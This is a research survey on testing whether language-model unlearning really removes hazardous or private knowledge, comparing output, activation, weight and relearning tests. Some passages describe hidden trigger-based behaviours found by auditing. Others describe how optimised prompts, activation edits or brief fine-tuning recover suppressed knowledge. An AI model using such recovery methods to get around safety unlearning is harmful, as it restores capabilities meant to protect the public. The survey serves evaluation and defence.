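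One experiment compares audits that use only a model's outputs with audits that also look inside it, although it concerned hidden behaviours, not forgotten facts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report work from an Anthropic fellowship programme in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 audited fine-tuned models without knowing what the fine-tuning had changed. The figures here come from an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Across 58 models with a hidden behaviour, each audited three times, the auditor identified the behaviour in 40% of audits when it saw only outputs, 61% when it could also push the model along the direction in which fine-tuning had changed it most, and 75% when it could read individual neurons as well.

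One of these models would discuss Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, yet the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the answers, using a description of how each model had been trained, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. Still, the example fairly illustrates the problem with output tests, which can only find behaviour that their prompts trigger.

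The results of tests inside the model are harder to interpret than its outputs. Hardly anyone will argue about what it means when a model writes "a beekeeper", but when a classifier finds beekeeping in the model's activations, it takes more work to say what it has found.

### Output probabilities

The first step beyond the written reply is to look at the probabilities behind it. A tester can calculate how likely the model is to give any particular answer by multiplying together the probabilities of the answer's words, each given the words before it. There is a leak at this level if the model ranks the correct answer higher, or gives it a larger share of the probability, than the reference model does.

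Standard WMDP scoring already uses probabilities, but only those of the option letters. To choose the right letter, a model must rank the right answer highest and also link that answer to its letter. Unlearning may break only the link. Suppose an unlearned model gives A, B, C and D about 25% each when asked about Halvane's father, and so scores at chance. If the same model gives the word "beekeeper" five times the probability of "baker", "tailor" or "welder", the letter probabilities miss most of the information it retains.

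Shone and Dunlap made this comparison on 23 public models that other people had put through unlearning, using WMDP-cyber, the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that accuracy on the usual letter-based test had fallen towards chance while the models' general performance held up. When Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities of the answer texts instead, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions the original model had got right.

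Ranking four answers at random would put the correct one first a quarter of the time, so "most" is far above chance. But the criterion is coarse, because a model that keeps 51% of its answers counts the same as one that keeps 95%, while a model that keeps 49% passes. It also compares each model with the original, not with one that never read the cybersecurity text. A model that had never read it might still rank some correct answers first because they are worded more plausibly than the wrong ones, and researchers dispute how much of what such tests recover is real knowledge. Infobae adds that the study did not test whether any of the 14 models could help someone carry out an attack.

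An earlier analysis of output probabilities seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) finds that unlearned models generally do not hide knowledge through the way they format their answers. The analysis checked whether models favoured the right option but wrote it in a form that the scoring program could not read. An unreadable reply scores 25% in that paper, the same as a guess, so a model that had merely stopped following the answer format would appear to have forgotten. The probabilities show whether the model favoured the right option even when its written reply is unreadable.

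The two findings are compatible because they concern different ways of losing the answer. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* mostly rules out the possibility that models choose correctly but express their choice badly. Shone and Dunlap removed the lettered options and found that some models that no longer chose correctly among them still favoured the text of the right answer. The subject differs too, since the 2025 results come from WMDP's biosecurity questions. The earlier paper should not be cited as evidence that output probabilities reveal nothing new, because it tested one form of concealment and the later study found a different one.

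The two papers differ more sharply over TAR, a method that trains a model to withstand later attempts to undo its safeguards. The 2025 paper counts TAR and RMU as robust removal, but Shone and Dunlap say TAR suppresses an answer the model has already computed. Output probabilities alone can't resolve this, because they come from the end of the computation. If a model works out an answer in its middle layers and the last few layers erase it, the final probabilities may look the same as if the model had never computed it.

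### What the activations show about unlearning methods

A language model's architecture helps explain how an answer could vanish on the way to the output. The model processes text in layers, and each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. The total after the last layer determines the probabilities of the next word. Within a layer, each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, called its output vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation. A tester with both the original and unlearned models can compare them neuron by neuron to see what unlearning changed.

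Shone and Dunlap propose two mechanisms based on this comparison. The first works like a backdoor, a change that stays dormant until a particular kind of input triggers it, in this case cybersecurity text. According to Infobae, certain neurons become 20 to 100 times more active on such text after unlearning and stay weak on other text. Their output fills the residual stream with noise, which disrupts the computation of the answer without deleting the information it uses. The methods with the best scores on the standard test work this way.

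An unlearning method scores well on a benchmark like WMDP if it greatly lowers accuracy on the hazardous questions and lowers it only a little elsewhere. A mechanism that suppresses answers whenever the hazardous subject comes up gives that result, and training can probably build one more easily than it can find and erase thousands of separate facts.

If the noise is an addition, removing it should bring answers back. Shone and Dunlap tried this with two methods, K-FADE and CUT. They found the overall direction in which unlearning had shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions and removed only that direction. According to 凤凰网, the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

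The starting figures are below one half. If Shone and Dunlap calculated them in the same way as the main result, these models were among the nine of 23 that did not count as keeping most of their answers. In that case, the nine can't all be counted as successes, because at least some of them held answers that a test of output probabilities missed and an intervention on the activations recovered.

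*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* had described the same kind of noise in 2024. It concludes that RMU works mostly by flooding the residual stream with "junk" in hazardous contexts, which makes the model incoherent. Clearing the junk restored most of the coherence and a significant proportion of the hazardous knowledge. The rest of that knowledge might be gone, or the intervention might have been too simple to reach it. The result suggests that one method can suppress part of its target and remove another part, so a developer may have to state how much was removed.

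In the second mechanism, which covers gradient ascent, TAR, NPO and its variant SimNPO, the model appears to compute the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it close to the output. 凤凰网 reports that training does this by raising the activity of neurons that were already active on all text, by a factor of 3 to 50 for most of these methods and a factor of several hundred for TAR. Because those neurons respond to all text, the damage extends to ordinary text as well as text on cybersecurity.

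This may explain the disagreement over TAR. If the last layers suppress answers that strongly, rewording the question will rarely help, because every wording passes through the same layers. A tester who varies the prompts will then judge the method robust, while one who reads the middle layers will still find the answer. TAR can fairly be called robust to rewording, but that doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

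Shone and Dunlap also partly reversed the unlearning in several models. They restored a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. For scale, one of the models they tested has about 460,000 neurons. Infobae reports that restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, so the better explanation is that these particular neurons were suppressing the answers, not that any disturbance brings them back.

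The evidence is limited because restoring the neurons recovered only some answers in some models, and the models were public research releases, not commercial systems. The method also requires a copy of the original model for comparison. The business magazine Inc. Russia notes that the study does not prove complete removal is impossible, since its results apply only to the models and methods examined.

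### Internal readouts and their errors

Comparing neurons shows how an unlearning method works, but testers more often use an internal readout to check whether a particular fact is still in the model. The readout is a small classifier trained on the model's activations. If it answers correctly on questions left out of its training, the activations carry the answer in a simple form, even if later layers never pass it on to the output.

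A readout can miss knowledge that is still present. Li and colleagues found readouts only slightly above chance on their unlearned model, and took this as a sign that the unlearning went deeper than the choice of an answer letter. But *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* recovered a good part of the knowledge by removing noise from the activations of a model unlearned with the same method. Large amounts of noise may keep a classifier from detecting the knowledge, much as they keep the model's own later layers from using it. A low readout score therefore shows only that this classifier could not find the fact in these activations, not that the fact is missing from the weights.

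The opposite error, concluding that a model still holds knowledge it has lost, is at least as serious. Researchers who tested internal readouts in May 2026 found that the readout's accuracy on a small test model was 1.000 after each of five unlearning methods. This looks like total failure, but they warn that it is not safe to rely on raw readout accuracy. One reason for caution is that a readout is itself a trained model. It may pick up patterns in the wording of the questions, or work out an answer from related facts that the model was supposed to keep. If old trades run in families in a certain region, and a question about a father's trade names the region, the readout could do well on fathers the model has never read about.

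The remedy is the same as for text. The tester also runs the readout on a reference model that never saw the forget set, and counts only the difference between the two scores. If the readout scores 0.80 on the unlearned model and 0.78 on the reference model, there is little sign of a leak, but a reference score of 0.30 would mean the unlearned model has a large one.

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (January 2026) tries to measure more exactly how much information about the forgotten data survives unlearning. It starts from the observation that simple readouts can often still decode this information from a model's activations, and it compares the activations before and after unlearning. The basic quantity is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. For a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, the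 activations carry one bit if they fully determine the answer and none if they don't help predict it.

Let Y be the information to be forgotten, B the activations before unlearning and A the activations after it. The decomposition separates what both sets of activations reveal from what only one of them reveals:

information in B about Y = shared part + part found only in B

information in A about Y = shared part + part found only in A

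The part found only in B is the knowledge that unlearning removed from the activations. The shared part is residual knowledge, which the model had before unlearning and still has. If B carries 1 bit about Halvane's father and A carries 0.4 bits, all of it shared, then unlearning has removed 0.6 bits and left 0.4. A fourth quantity covers information available only from the two sets together.

This is more useful than a pass or fail result, and the paper finds that residual knowledge is associated with greater susceptibility to attacks that reconstruct the forgotten data. However, the method compares the same model before and after unlearning. If a model that never saw the data would carry 0.3 of those 0.4 bits, inferred from its other training data, most of the residue would not indicate failed unlearning. The quantities are also estimates, and mutual information is hard to estimate from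 high-dimensional activations.

### Looking for traces in the parameters

Activations exist only while a model is processing input, so a readout still depends on the tester's choice of questions. In *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024) look for the knowledge in the weights, which don't depend on the input.

Hong and colleagues work with the same output vectors that Shone and Dunlap examine. A tester can compare such a vector with the model's vocabulary and list the words it makes more likely. For most vectors the list is a jumble, but for some it is recognisably about one thing; for example, it might contain "Hogwarts", "Dumbledore" and "wizard". Hong and colleagues call these vectors concept vectors. They confirmed that damaging one impairs the model's answers about its concept, and built a benchmark of several hundred concepts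 with their vectors in two open models.

The tester unlearns a concept and measures how much its vector has changed. Hong and colleagues found that existing unlearning methods hardly altered the vectors and mostly suppressed their use while the model was running. When they damaged the vectors directly, the model lost the associated knowledge and became much less susceptible to prompts designed to get around the unlearning. This second effect links a measurement of the weights to something an attacker could do.

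An unchanged vector is good evidence against a claim of removal, but a changed vector is much weaker evidence for it, because the concept may have other traces. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, the companion to Shone and Dunlap's unlearning study, finds that a tester usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. For 15 of the 18 facts tested, it took between 44 and 273 neurons, according to 凤凰网. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a tester can still make sense of them, but there are so many that checking one vector per concept would be incomplete.

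In the same study, Shone and Dunlap disabled the neurons that helped a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. The model then named Jorge Luis Borges, another celebrated Latin American author, instead of Gabriel García Márquez. The deletion removed the fact, but the related facts that remained were enough for a good guess. Another neuron, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting that neuron to remove knowledge of the tool would also interfere with the model's recall of the Gospel's author.

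Infobae reports that this overlap leads Shone and Dunlap to suggest that a method that truly erased the hazardous information might do badly on current benchmarks, because it would also remove neighbouring knowledge and lose points for general ability. If so, the benchmarks favour methods that suppress knowledge over methods that remove it. Shone and Dunlap also doubt that a trained model can completely forget cybersecurity knowledge that was missing from the list of data to be forgotten, and they propose keeping such knowledge separate from the start of training.

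### Changing the weights: the Deeb and Roger test

The tests so far look for knowledge in the model as it is. A relearning test tries to bring the knowledge back by brief further training. The obvious form of this test is flawed, because a model that is trained on Halvane's father and then answers correctly about him may simply have learned the fact again.

Deeb and Roger (2024) designed an evaluation that avoids this, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* It proceeds as follows:

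1. The tester assembles a set of facts of the same general kind, chosen so that knowing some of them does not help anyone guess the others.
2. The developer's method unlearns all of them.
3. The tester divides the facts into two groups and trains the unlearned model on the first group only.
4. The tester asks about the second group, which the further training never mentioned.
5. The tester compares the accuracy on the second group with the original model's accuracy before unlearning.

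The test works only if the two groups of facts in the first step are independent. Suppose the first group includes the fact that Halvane published his first novel in 1971 at the age of 40, and the second includes his year of birth. A model could calculate the second fact from the first, so its success would not be evidence that unlearning had left the birth year in the weights. The birthdays of randomly named strangers can't be worked out from one another, so if training on some of them brings back the rest, the rest must still have been in the weights.

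Deeb and Roger used four sets of facts. Three covered things models learn in ordinary pretraining: the years of historical events, general academic questions, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. The fourth was a list of random birthdays, which they had to teach the model first. A companion post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, lists the three methods they examined: gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set; RMU; and training the model on wrong answers. All three used plain text containing the facts, not the evaluation's multiple-choice questions, so they could not succeed merely by impairing the model's performance on one question format.

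For facts learned in pretraining, the further training restored 88% of the model's accuracy before unlearning. A model that first answered 80% of the held-out questions correctly would answer about 70% after unlearning and retraining. The 88% figure slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing alone would score 25%. Counting only accuracy above that level, the model in this example would regain 45 of its original 55 points, or about 82%. That is still a very large recovery for facts that the retraining never mentioned.

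The further training could also have taught the model something more general, such as to answer questions of this kind instead of avoiding them. The test would still be valid, because if such a lesson is enough to bring back independent facts, unlearning had suppressed those facts rather than removed them. A reference model given the same training would learn the same lesson but would still be unable to state the facts.

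Deeb and Roger also conclude that unlearning methods may look more robust when they remove facts the model learned in a short extra round of fine-tuning than when they remove facts learned in pretraining. This affects most of the evidence on unlearning. TOFU depends on such fine-tuning, so it may overestimate how well a method would work on facts learned in pretraining.

Relearning also exposes a limit of comparing a model's outputs with those of a reference model. Researchers took a model that had a capability and trained it to copy the output probabilities of a reference model that had never learned it, until the two behaved almost identically. Measured by outputs, this is close to perfect forgetting. But when the researchers then trained both models on the capability, the copy learned it much faster than the reference, so its weights had retained something that comparing outputs did not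 detect.

Other work has found that even brief further training on unrelated material can bring back much of what an unlearning method designed for safety appeared to have removed. This matters to anyone who publishes a model's weights, because people routinely fine-tune the models they download, and some may undo the unlearning by accident.

A relearning test that fails to recover the lost knowledge proves less than one that succeeds, because the tester may have trained the model for too short a time or on too few facts. If the tester trains for much longer, however, the model may learn new material that only resembles what it lost. The tester therefore needs a reference model that has had exactly the same further training, and should report how much training each result took. Some researchers also hope to use the results of tests that change the model's weights to predict the results of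 other tests.

### Eight tests on one model

Most of the studies above test a single level in depth. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) were the first to examine one forgetting claim in many ways. They tested a version of Llama-2 that Eldan and Russinovich had trained in 2023 to forget the Harry Potter books. Eldan and Russinovich had judged it mainly by "familiarity", a score for how much the model's continuations of a passage show knowledge of the books, and by that measure it had forgotten nearly everything.

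| Test | Access needed | What the tester looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Other languages | Text only | Whether familiarity returns outside English |
| Prompts designed to get around the unlearning | Text only | Whether the model reveals more than under plain prompts |
| Relearning from context | Text only | Whether a few facts in the prompt bring out others |
| Relearning from fine-tuning | Weight changes | Whether brief training brings the knowledge back |
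| Downstream tasks | Text only | Whether the model can still answer questions about the books |
| Latent knowledge | Internal activations | Whether a readout can still find the answers |
| Comparison with a simple instruction | Text only | Whether unlearning does better than telling the original model to act as if it had forgotten |
| Side effects | Text only | Whether the model has lost knowledge of related subjects |

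The unlearning generalised well when measured by familiarity, but not on other measures. Lynch and colleagues could reliably extract above-baseline amounts of knowledge from the unlearned model. It did about as well as the original on questions about Harry Potter, and readouts showed comparable latent knowledge in the two. It had also lost some knowledge of related subjects that it was meant to keep.

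These results support both this view and the case for varied questions. Ordinary questions were enough to show that the model still knew the books, so in this instance the tester could reject the claim without looking inside. The readouts helped explain the correct answers. A model might answer a Harry Potter question correctly by luck or from a hint in its prompt, but if its activations carry about as much information as the original model's, it is more likely that unlearning left the knowledge in place.

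The eight tests do not correspond to eight kinds of probe in the grid. Six need only text, and two of the eight measure something other than a leak. The comparison with an instruction assesses whether the unlearning was worth the effort, and the test for side effects measures what else it damaged. The audit also covered only one model and one unlearning method, both early, so its findings do not transfer to later methods. Its lasting contribution is to show that a developer can choose a single measure, see the unlearning generalise well on it, and still be wrong about the model.

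### Who has the access

The strongest practical objection is that few outsiders can run these internal tests on a closed model. A standard that requires them may leave regulators and the people whose data is at stake relying on the developer's account. Even a tester who has the unlearned model's weights needs the original model to compare neurons, and a developer who has used unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge has good reason not to share the version that still contains it.

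The developer makes the claim and has all the access needed to support it. A developer who says that its model no longer contains some knowledge can run a readout and a relearning test, publish the results, and let an auditor repeat the tests under supervision. If it won't, it can make the smaller claim that users are unlikely to see the knowledge. The objection about access mostly disappears for models with published weights. Shone and Dunlap used 23 models that anyone could download, and the neurons they examined need no additional training or labels.

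This reply is less convincing when a developer tests its own model, because the developer can still choose the readout, the layer and the amount of retraining. Xue and colleagues' worry about flattering results applies as much to these choices as to the choice of questions. The reply helps even less when a person wants a company to delete their records. They cannot inspect the weights and probably have no auditor acting for them, so they cannot run the tests that could show whether their data is still in the model.

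## The case for a short standard suite, and the problem of false alarms

Varied questions and internal tests both add to the tests a developer must run. A third group prefers a few tests that every developer runs in the same way, because otherwise nobody can compare the results. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* attributes inconsistencies between studies to the lack of a unified standard. For example, *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) reports that RMU's developers introduced it only for WMDP, and that researchers implemented NPO differently for TOFU and MUSE. If two developers choose their own probes, the better score may only reflect easier probes.

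A short suite also costs less to run, and a tester can match it to the claim. If a publisher complains that a model reprints its articles, the tester needs to test for reprinting. A readout of the model's middle layers would not show whether the model reprints them.

Wide testing also produces more false alarms. Every probe has some chance of raising one, so a tester who keeps adding probes will eventually find a "leak" in a model that has forgotten everything it was supposed to forget. The developer may then drop a method that works, or repeat the unlearning and damage knowledge the model was meant to keep.

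This argument assumes that the tester compares each result with a reference model. Without one, three tests can mislead as easily as thirty.

### MUSE and its six criteria

According to Dorna and colleagues, the three most used unlearning benchmarks are TOFU, WMDP and MUSE. Of these, MUSE comes closest to a standard suite. It uses BBC news articles published after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books, and sets six criteria.

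| Criterion | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| No verbatim memorisation | Gives the model the start of a forget-set passage and measures how far its continuation overlaps with the real one |
| No knowledge memorisation | Asks questions about the forget set and measures word overlap with the stored answers |
| No privacy leakage | Tries to tell forget-set passages from passages the model never saw, using the probabilities the model gives to their words |
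| Utility preservation | Asks questions about the retain set |
| Scalability | Repeats the tests with larger forget sets, up to 3.3 million tokens of news instead of 0.8 million |
| Sustainability | Applies several unlearning requests one after another and repeats the tests |

Someone whose data is in the model will care most about memorisation and privacy leakage. The developer also has to keep the model useful as deletion requests continue to arrive. Only the memorisation and privacy tests check for leaks, and they need access to at most the model's output probabilities.

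The privacy test shows why the reference model matters. Its basic quantity is the AUC, which is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen passage from one group above a randomly chosen passage from another. An AUC of 0.5 means that the score cannot tell forget-set passages from unseen ones. MUSE then defines

privacy leakage = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the reference model) ÷ AUC of the reference model

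and accepts values between −5% and 5%. On the news articles, the reference model had an AUC of 0.47 and the original model an AUC near 0, because the original found the articles it had trained on much more predictable than unseen ones. Some unlearning methods overshot and pushed the AUC above 0.7. Those models found the forgotten articles stranger than articles they had never seen, which also reveals that the articles were once in the training data.

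Even this small suite exposes failures that a single test would miss. One version of NPO scored 1.2 for verbatim overlap on the news articles, compared with 20.8 for the reference model. It scored 54.6 on questions about the same articles, compared with 33.1 for the reference model and 63.9 for the original model. It had stopped reproducing the articles but could still answer many questions about them. Plain gradient ascent came closest to the privacy target on news, at 5.2%, but its score on the retain set fell from 55.2 to 0.

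### Testing the metrics themselves

A standard suite needs metrics whose scores depend on whether a model has the knowledge and on little else. To check this, Dorna and colleagues trained 30 versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the facts in TOFU's largest forget set, presented in different forms such as biographies and reworded questions, and another 30 on similar text without those facts. A metric's faithfulness is the AUC between the two groups, which is the chance that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it.

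They also measured robustness, on a pool of about 400 unlearned models. For each metric, they kept only models that had stayed usable and that the metric counted as unlearned. One test stored the weights at lower precision, which adds no knowledge and so should not raise the score. The other trained the models on the forget set again and compared how fast they gained:

relearning robustness = gain of the reference model ÷ gain of the unlearned model, capped at 1

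If the reference gains 0.1 and the unlearned model gains 0.2, the result is 0.5, which suggests the metric had passed a model that still had knowledge in its weights. The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness. These are six of the 12 metrics tested.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Lower precision | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
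| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Min-K, a privacy test | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Extraction strength did best overall. It measures how much of the answer the tester must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. If a model needs the first 5 words of a 20-word answer, its extraction strength is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. Exact memorisation is the share of words the model predicts correctly when given all the preceding words of the answer. A version of the truth ratio that Dorna and colleagues adapted to measure knowledge separated the two groups best.

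Word overlap, which MUSE uses for both kinds of memorisation, had a faithfulness of 0.79. So in about a fifth of random pairs, a model that had never seen the facts scored higher than one that had learned them. A metric can also look robust because it responds to very little. The probability of a reworded answer scored 0.98 on relearning but had the lowest faithfulness of all 12 metrics. The harmonic mean is meant to penalise that combination.

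These results come from one small model and one set of invented authors, and Dorna and colleagues accept that others need to extend them. But the results do show that a tester can measure a metric's errors before relying on it. They also show that testing in a common framework can be quick. An experiment on the 1B model takes about 15 minutes, so all 27 trials they gave each of eight unlearning methods would take about 54 hours in total.

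Studies that run the same tests can still rank unlearning methods differently. Dorna and colleagues ranked SimNPO first of eight methods when they combined scores for memorisation, privacy and utility, but found that other ways of combining the scores can produce very different rankings. So a standard suite has to fix the scoring formula as well as the tests.

### Questions that give the answer away

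The wording of a multiple-choice question can point to the right option. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) found that always choosing the longest option scored 46% on WMDP's biosecurity questions, where random guessing should score 25%.

They then gave three language models the options without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three chose the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions. If each model had guessed at random, all three would have been right on about 20.

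An unlearned model that scores 40% on this test may therefore know nothing about biosecurity. A probe that raises a model's score from 25% to 40% may only have restored the model's ability to spot a well-written option. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and used the remaining 868.

### Answers worked out from other knowledge

MUSE shows that a model can score well above zero on questions about text it never trained on. In the book part of the benchmark, the reference model had not trained on the Harry Potter books, but it had trained on the retain set, which consists of pages from a fan wiki about them. It scored 28.9 on questions about the books, compared with 59.4 for the model that had trained on them. A tester who expected zero would count the 28.9 points as a leak.

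Some of that score is accidental word overlap, and some probably comes from the wiki. Comparing against the reference model accounts for both, so the tester doesn't have to separate them. The comparison matters most for multi-step questions, which give a model more related facts to reason from.

### Tests that teach the answer

Some probes add information to the model that is then counted as knowledge it already had. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows this for relearning tests and for prompts optimised by computer search.

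To examine relearning, they wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 invented authors. They used Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed and so could not have known anything about those authors. After they trained it on some of the questions, its accuracy rose significantly on questions about different authors. The questions must share patterns that help a model guess, so a similar rise in an unlearned model would be weak evidence that it still remembered the authors. Deeb and Roger's relearning test requires that knowing some of the facts doesn't help in guessing the others, and TOFU doesn't meet that condition.

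Feng and colleagues examined earlier work in which an optimised prompt, a string of 100 tokens placed before each question, brought an unlearned model to nearly 55% on WMDP's biosecurity questions. They estimated that the answers behind such a score amount to about 1,430 bits and that the string could carry about 1,500, so the string might have contained the answers. But the search for the prompt had used fewer than ten questions, so the string is unlikely to have held the answers to more than a thousand others.

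Their experiment is more convincing. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the test questions until it overfitted, then searched for a string that helped this copy. When they used the string with the original model, which had not been trained on the questions, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have supplied information or helped the model use what it already knew. Either way, the original model had never undergone unlearning, so the rise could not be a sign of failed unlearning.

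The scoring method can also make knowledge appear to recover. With an optimised string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues read its choice from the probabilities of the option letters, but 26.3% when they checked the answers it wrote. In another test, models unlearned with NPO seemed to have memorised more than the original model when they had to write out the answer. Unlearning can hardly have added knowledge, so the metric must have responded to something else.

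Some recoveries are hard to explain this way. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which the score of a model unlearned with RMU rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after training on a handful of examples from outside the forget set. The original model had scored 64.4%. Such a small set of examples cannot contain the answers to a thousand questions, so it is more likely that RMU had suppressed the knowledge.

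### General improvement and broken output

Unlearning can damage a model so badly that it fails every test. Anything that repairs the damage will then raise the model's score on the forgotten subject along with its other scores. A small, informal study posted on a forum in 2026 illustrates the problem. A researcher tried to recover biosecurity knowledge from six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each made with a different method.

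One of its tests trained the models briefly on school mathematics. The version unlearned with gradient difference then rose from 26.4% to 54.1% on WMDP's biosecurity questions. It also rose from 24.9% to 54.7% on the general test MMLU, so it had become better at multiple-choice questions in general, which could explain the biosecurity gain without a leak. The RMU version rose from 28.1% to 69.5% on biosecurity while its MMLU score fell from 62.5% to 59.2%, so general improvement cannot explain its gain.

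Another test removed the direction in which unlearning had shifted the model's activations. The NPO version's WMDP score rose from 26.6% to 56.4%, although it wrote incoherent text in response to any question. WMDP scores only the answer letter, so it cannot detect the incoherence.

The researcher then read what two other versions wrote on questions where the intervention had changed their answer. Only 40% of the recovered answers from the RMU version seemed genuine, meaning that the model's reasoning supported the option it chose. The figure was 47% for a variant of RMU. In the remaining cases, the text either didn't support the chosen option or contradicted it.

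As a baseline, on questions that the same two versions had answered correctly all along, the reasoning supported the answer only 63% and 60% of the time. Much of the incoherence therefore came from the unlearning rather than the recovery. The percentages are rough because the samples were small and the categories depended on judgement, but they still suggest that a rise in letter accuracy can overstate how much usable knowledge has come back.

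### Controls

The best control is the reference model. It controls for guessable questions and inference from retained facts, because it can guess and infer too. It also controls for tests that teach, as long as it gets the same prompt or further training. It works less well for general improvement, because it has no damage to repair.

A second control, which needs no extra model, is to ask questions about facts the model never learned, written in the same style as the questions about the forget set. Suppose the tester invents another novelist, Ines Korvald, and keeps all text about her out of the training. Before a relearning test, the unlearned model scores 25% on questions about Halvane and 25% on questions about Korvald. Afterwards it scores 45% on Halvane and 38% on Korvald. Because the model never learned about Korvald, 13 of the 20 points gained on Halvane probably have a cause other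 than recovered knowledge, and only the remaining 7 count towards a leak.

Dorna and colleagues used TOFU's own procedure to generate extra unseen data for their privacy tests, and MUSE sets aside unseen news articles for the same purpose. The method works well with invented people but less well with real subjects. To ask about virology facts the model was never taught, a tester has to know what was in the training data and find facts as easy to infer as the forgotten ones.

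For hazardous knowledge, the closest thing to a true reference is a model trained from scratch on filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase by excluding every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. Average scores on four general tests hardly changed, at 55.5% with the filter and 56.1% without it.

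| Test on WMDP's biosecurity questions | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, the 405 guessable questions | 73.3% | 49.1% |
| Multiple choice, the other questions | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Gap-filling | 36.3% | 24.4% |

In the gap-filling test, the model sees the question without the options, and the tester compares the probabilities of the four answer texts. The filtered model scored at chance on this test, but about 10 points above chance on multiple choice, even without the guessable questions. The unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance on multiple choice. A tester who used 25% as the baseline would conclude that the filtered model had more than half of the unfiltered model's knowledge if they used multiple choice, and none of it if they used gap-filling.

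The filter was not perfect, so some of those 10 points may be knowledge from documents it missed. But O'Brien and colleagues saw the same split when they altered the models' internal activations to draw out correct answers. The filtered models' multiple-choice scores rose, but their gap-filling scores stayed low. The researchers suspect the alteration brought out general tricks for multiple-choice tests. The same rise in an unlearned model would have looked like recovered knowledge.

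Filtered models can also show that an alarm is real. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models further on ordinary encyclopedia text. The biosecurity scores of the filtered models, which had never learned the material, did not change. Other models had learned it and then had it suppressed by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles activations on the unwanted subject. The same training quickly undid that suppression. Since the text did not raise the filtered models' scores, it probably did not teach the material to the other models either.

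This control is expensive. The project's training runs came under a $476,000 computing contract, and its models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones. A filtered model is a proper reference only for a model with the same design and, apart from the filtered material, the same training data. For other models, researchers can still use it to find which tests give high scores to a model that never learned the subject.

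### The arithmetic of many probes

Controls do not remove chance variation. Testers often accept a 5% false-alarm rate for a single probe, which is also what TOFU's forget-quality threshold implies. If a tester runs 12 independent probes at that rate on a model that has truly forgotten, then

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

Suppose a suite has 12 probes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and a single alarm is enough to reject a claim of unlearning. If the probes err independently, the suite would reject 46% of successful unlearning. With three probes, it would reject 14%. The 46% figure is too high if the 12 probes are versions of much the same question, because their false alarms would tend to occur together.

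The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted false-alarm rate by the number of probes. Each of the 12 probes then gets a threshold of 5% ÷ 12, or about 0.42%. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, whether or not the probes are independent.

The stricter threshold misses more real leaks. Suppose a leak puts a probe's result 2.5 standard errors above the reference on average, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance variation. At the 5% threshold, the tester raises an alarm above 1.64 standard errors and detects the leak about 80% of the time. At the 0.42% threshold, the cutoff is 2.64 standard errors, and the tester detects the same leak only about 45% of the time. To get back to 80%, the tester needs nearly twice as many questions for each probe.

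The correction also doesn't fix systematic errors. The filtered model scored 35.4% on 868 multiple-choice questions, about seven standard errors above the 25% expected by chance. A tester who used chance as the baseline would raise a false alarm even at the strictest of these thresholds, and asking more questions would only make the mistaken result look more certain. Avoiding this error requires a better baseline than chance.

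### What a short suite misses

People who favour wide testing accept that probes produce false alarms, but conclude that every probe needs a control. A tester can check an alarm by repeating the probe on a reference model, reading the answers and looking for general improvement. If a leak would show up only on a probe nobody ran, the tester has nothing to check and the developer reports a success.

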